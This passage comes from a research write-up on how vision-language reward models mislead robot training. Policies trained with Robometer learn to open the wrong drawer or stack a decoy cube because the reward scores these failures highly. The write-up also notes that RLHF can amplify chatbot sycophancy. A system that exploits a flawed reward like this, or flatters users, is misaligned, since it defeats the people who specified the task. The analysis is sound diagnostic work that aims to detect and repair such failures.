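Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every run trained with Robometer and by at most 4.1 points in any run trained with the simulator's signal. Two groups of five runs would rarely separate this cleanly by chance (p = 0.008), and three more runs of each kind gave a similar result.

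The recipe in the last row penalizes the robot for every step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer executions, this cutoff stopped 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes. It also stopped the failures earlier on average, so opening the wrong drawer brought a smaller total penalty than opening the right one.

These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. The share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's signal.

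The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a real robot arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row covers 120 attempts, and the two rows for trained policies each combine three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

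After training with Robometer, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25), but all three Robometer policies had more wrong-object failures than any of the other policies.

### Why the usual checks pass

Before trusting a reward model, researchers commonly check whether it separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Here the success rate rose, but only the comparison runs showed that it could have risen further and that much of the other change was harmful.

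Robometer also passed the first check. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But when all the failures involved the wrong object, the AUROC was only 0.539.

Both numbers can be right because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. The initial policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts. Of these, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which achieved little and were easy to recognize. For those, the AUROC was 0.914, so

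(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same images again. For "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to about 0.01 or 0.02. For "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for attempts that had opened the top one. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin. So both models identified the task as opening a drawer but did not reliably use the word specifying which one. This fits the earlier test by Liu and colleagues, in which Robometer did little better than chance when they changed the object in an instruction.

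Liang and colleagues included mismatched instructions in Robometer's training, but they drew them from the whole dataset, so a model could probably reject most of them without telling one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object in the same scene.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

It isn't obvious why wrong-object failures should become more common when successes score at least as well. The explanation comes from a standard description of reward training, in which the policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

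maximize E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ p).

Here p(τ) is the probability of an execution τ before training, q(τ) is its probability afterwards, and r(τ) is its reward. E_q[r] is the average reward after training. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q log(q/p) over all executions. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old policy, so a larger β means the policy changes less.

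To find the best q, define

q*(τ) = p(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(q*/p) + β log Z. After substituting this for r, the terms with p cancel, and the quantity to maximize becomes

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the best solution. Under q*, an execution's frequency is proportional to its old frequency times exp(reward/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the same formula appears in statistical physics as the Boltzmann distribution.

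On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The next table applies the rule to these averages with β = 0.5. It is only an illustration, because that value of β is arbitrary and individual attempts don't all score their group's average.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × exp | Share after |
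|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Both of the high-scoring outcomes grow at the expense of the low-scoring one. For gentle training, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the rule simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (outcome's average score − overall average) / β).

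An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, which is only 0.32 here because most attempts achieve so little. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Gentle training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

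In a second drawer study with a different initial policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same test attempts before and after training with Robometer. Over five runs, 302 failures that did not involve the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

The researchers also applied the rule to the individual scores of the first policy's 512 attempts, choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The rule predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match was unlikely because the learning algorithm limits the size of each update instead of applying this penalty, and because training can produce new behavior, while the rule only accounts for changes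 in how often the old behavior occurs.

### When success falls too

With stronger training (a smaller β), the average scores matter less and the highest scores matter more. If most of the highest-scoring attempts are wrong-object failures, these failures will eventually displace the successes as well.

This happened in a smaller experiment with a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. Luo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The ordinary check on success would have detected this, as well as the arm that earned a perfect classifier score without moving the object to its marker. It would also have detected a failure in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, where a policy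 practised a nut-assembly task with an untrained VLM predicting its reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

An error in a reward model that is almost invisible under gentle training can therefore become obvious under strong training. Liang and colleagues, the RRM-Bench-1K team, conclude that a reward has to be more accurate the harder a policy optimizes against it. They would test a reward on selecting attempts and rejecting bad ones before using it for full policy training.

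### Predicting the result with two cubes

The rule needs only attempts from before training, so it can be used to make predictions. Luo and colleagues tested these predictions on a second task, in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube lies nearby, and stacking the decoy instead is the wrong-object failure.

The initial policy was trained on demonstrations split evenly between the two cubes, and the policy mostly chose a cube by position instead of color. If it reaches for one position more often, it reaches for the other less often, so a decoy stack mainly replaces a target stack. The decoy stack's score should therefore be compared with the target stack's, not with the average attempt's.

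When the decoy cube was almost the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the second position. With the decoy there, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73. The researchers recorded a prediction for each of three layouts before training.

| Layout | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After training with Robometer |
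|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first layout, the robot stopped making stacks with the wrong object when it was trained on the simulator's record of success, so the task itself was learnable.

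The third layout includes the same near-red scenes that went wrong in the first, but mixing in an obvious blue decoy reversed the outcome. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy, and because the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, those scores also steered it away from the near-red one.

Success rose to 88% and 84% in the two harmless layouts, but the robot may not have learned to look for the bright red cube. In each layout, the target stayed in the same position during training and testing, so a robot that had learned only which position to reach for would do just as well. Such a robot would presumably stack the decoy if someone swapped the cubes.

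### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and all other failures.
3. Use the proposed reward to score them all.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

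The check took between 120 and 512 executions per study, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos. The check gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training. It also flagged the problem in video of the real robot, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all attempts.

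The fourth step requires judgment about which executions the wrong-object failures would replace. In the second layout with the cubes, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Comparing the decoy stacks with all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have raised a false alarm. The researchers chose the right comparison because they had noticed that the policy picked cubes by position. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to label.

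*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested whether a reward's scores on recordings, the usual test, predict how well robots trained with it perform. The study trained robots with five versions of Robometer on three real tasks. The robots' success rates had a correlation of 0.24 with AUROC and 0.40 with the score for ranking attempts, but with only 15 pairs of results, neither could be distinguished from zero. The scores were enough to identify the one clearly broken reward, but not to rank the better ones reliably.

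### Larger policies

The policies in the drawer and cube experiments were built for a single task and trained on few scenes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used π0, a much more general VLA and the predecessor of π0.5. Their reward combined Robometer's progress estimate with a person's judgment of whether the attempt succeeded. Even so, when the robot practised stacking cups, its success rate fell from 45% to 5%. Robometer estimated progress at about 0.5 before any cup had moved, because some were already stacked.

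Adapting Robometer with a few examples of failure per task raised average success over the three tasks from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on where the failures came from. This supports the call by Tian and colleagues for more recordings of bad behavior, which they made without retraining the reward model. But when tested on recorded attempts, a model adapted with 20 of the policy's own attempts per task did worse than the original, while one adapted with ten did better. The researchers didn't report wrong-object failures separately, so it's unclear whether these became more common in any of the cases where average success rose.

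Robometer reports a better result with π0, which learned to avoid moving the wrong object in the paper's bowl experiment. The difference may be due to the objects. A bowl doesn't look much like the other things in a dish rack, while the drawers differed mainly in position and the near-red decoy only slightly in color. VLMs are known to handle spatial descriptions poorly, so a general policy trained with Robometer might do well in one kitchen and open the wrong drawer in the next. Nobody has yet run the drawer experiment with a large VLA.

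### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, training more gently won't solve it. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures were already rising after 10 of the 40 training rounds and kept rising. Subtracting each attempt's score under the "top drawer" instruction from its score under the "middle drawer" instruction doesn't work either. Robometer reverses the two instructions, so the difference is usually larger for wrong-object failures than for successes.

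A small success classifier trained on 384 executions labelled by the simulator did work as a reward. In the second drawer study, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But it has to be retrained on new labels for each task.

Luo and colleagues' other solution needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started in the recorded scene and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer closed, and the robot appears to have achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61.

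Training on this re-rendered reward gave almost the same results as training on the simulator's completion signal. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points. In the cube layout that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, versus 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's ordinary scores.

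Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the robot's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule took away the reward for almost all of its successful attempts.

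The repair depends on a simulator, because a program cannot edit the state of a real cabinet before scoring. The policy here trained in simulation and then moved to a real robot, but a robot that practises in a real kitchen would need another way to produce the edited images.

Resetting the unnamed objects also hides any damage to them. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the vase is standing again when Robometer scores the attempt. Such a reward would need a separate penalty for side effects.

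The method also needs an instruction that names everything that should move, as "open the middle drawer" does. "Clear the table" names only the table, so the program would put all the dishes back on it before scoring, and a robot that had cleared it perfectly would get no credit. A person or another model would first have to work out which objects the request was about.
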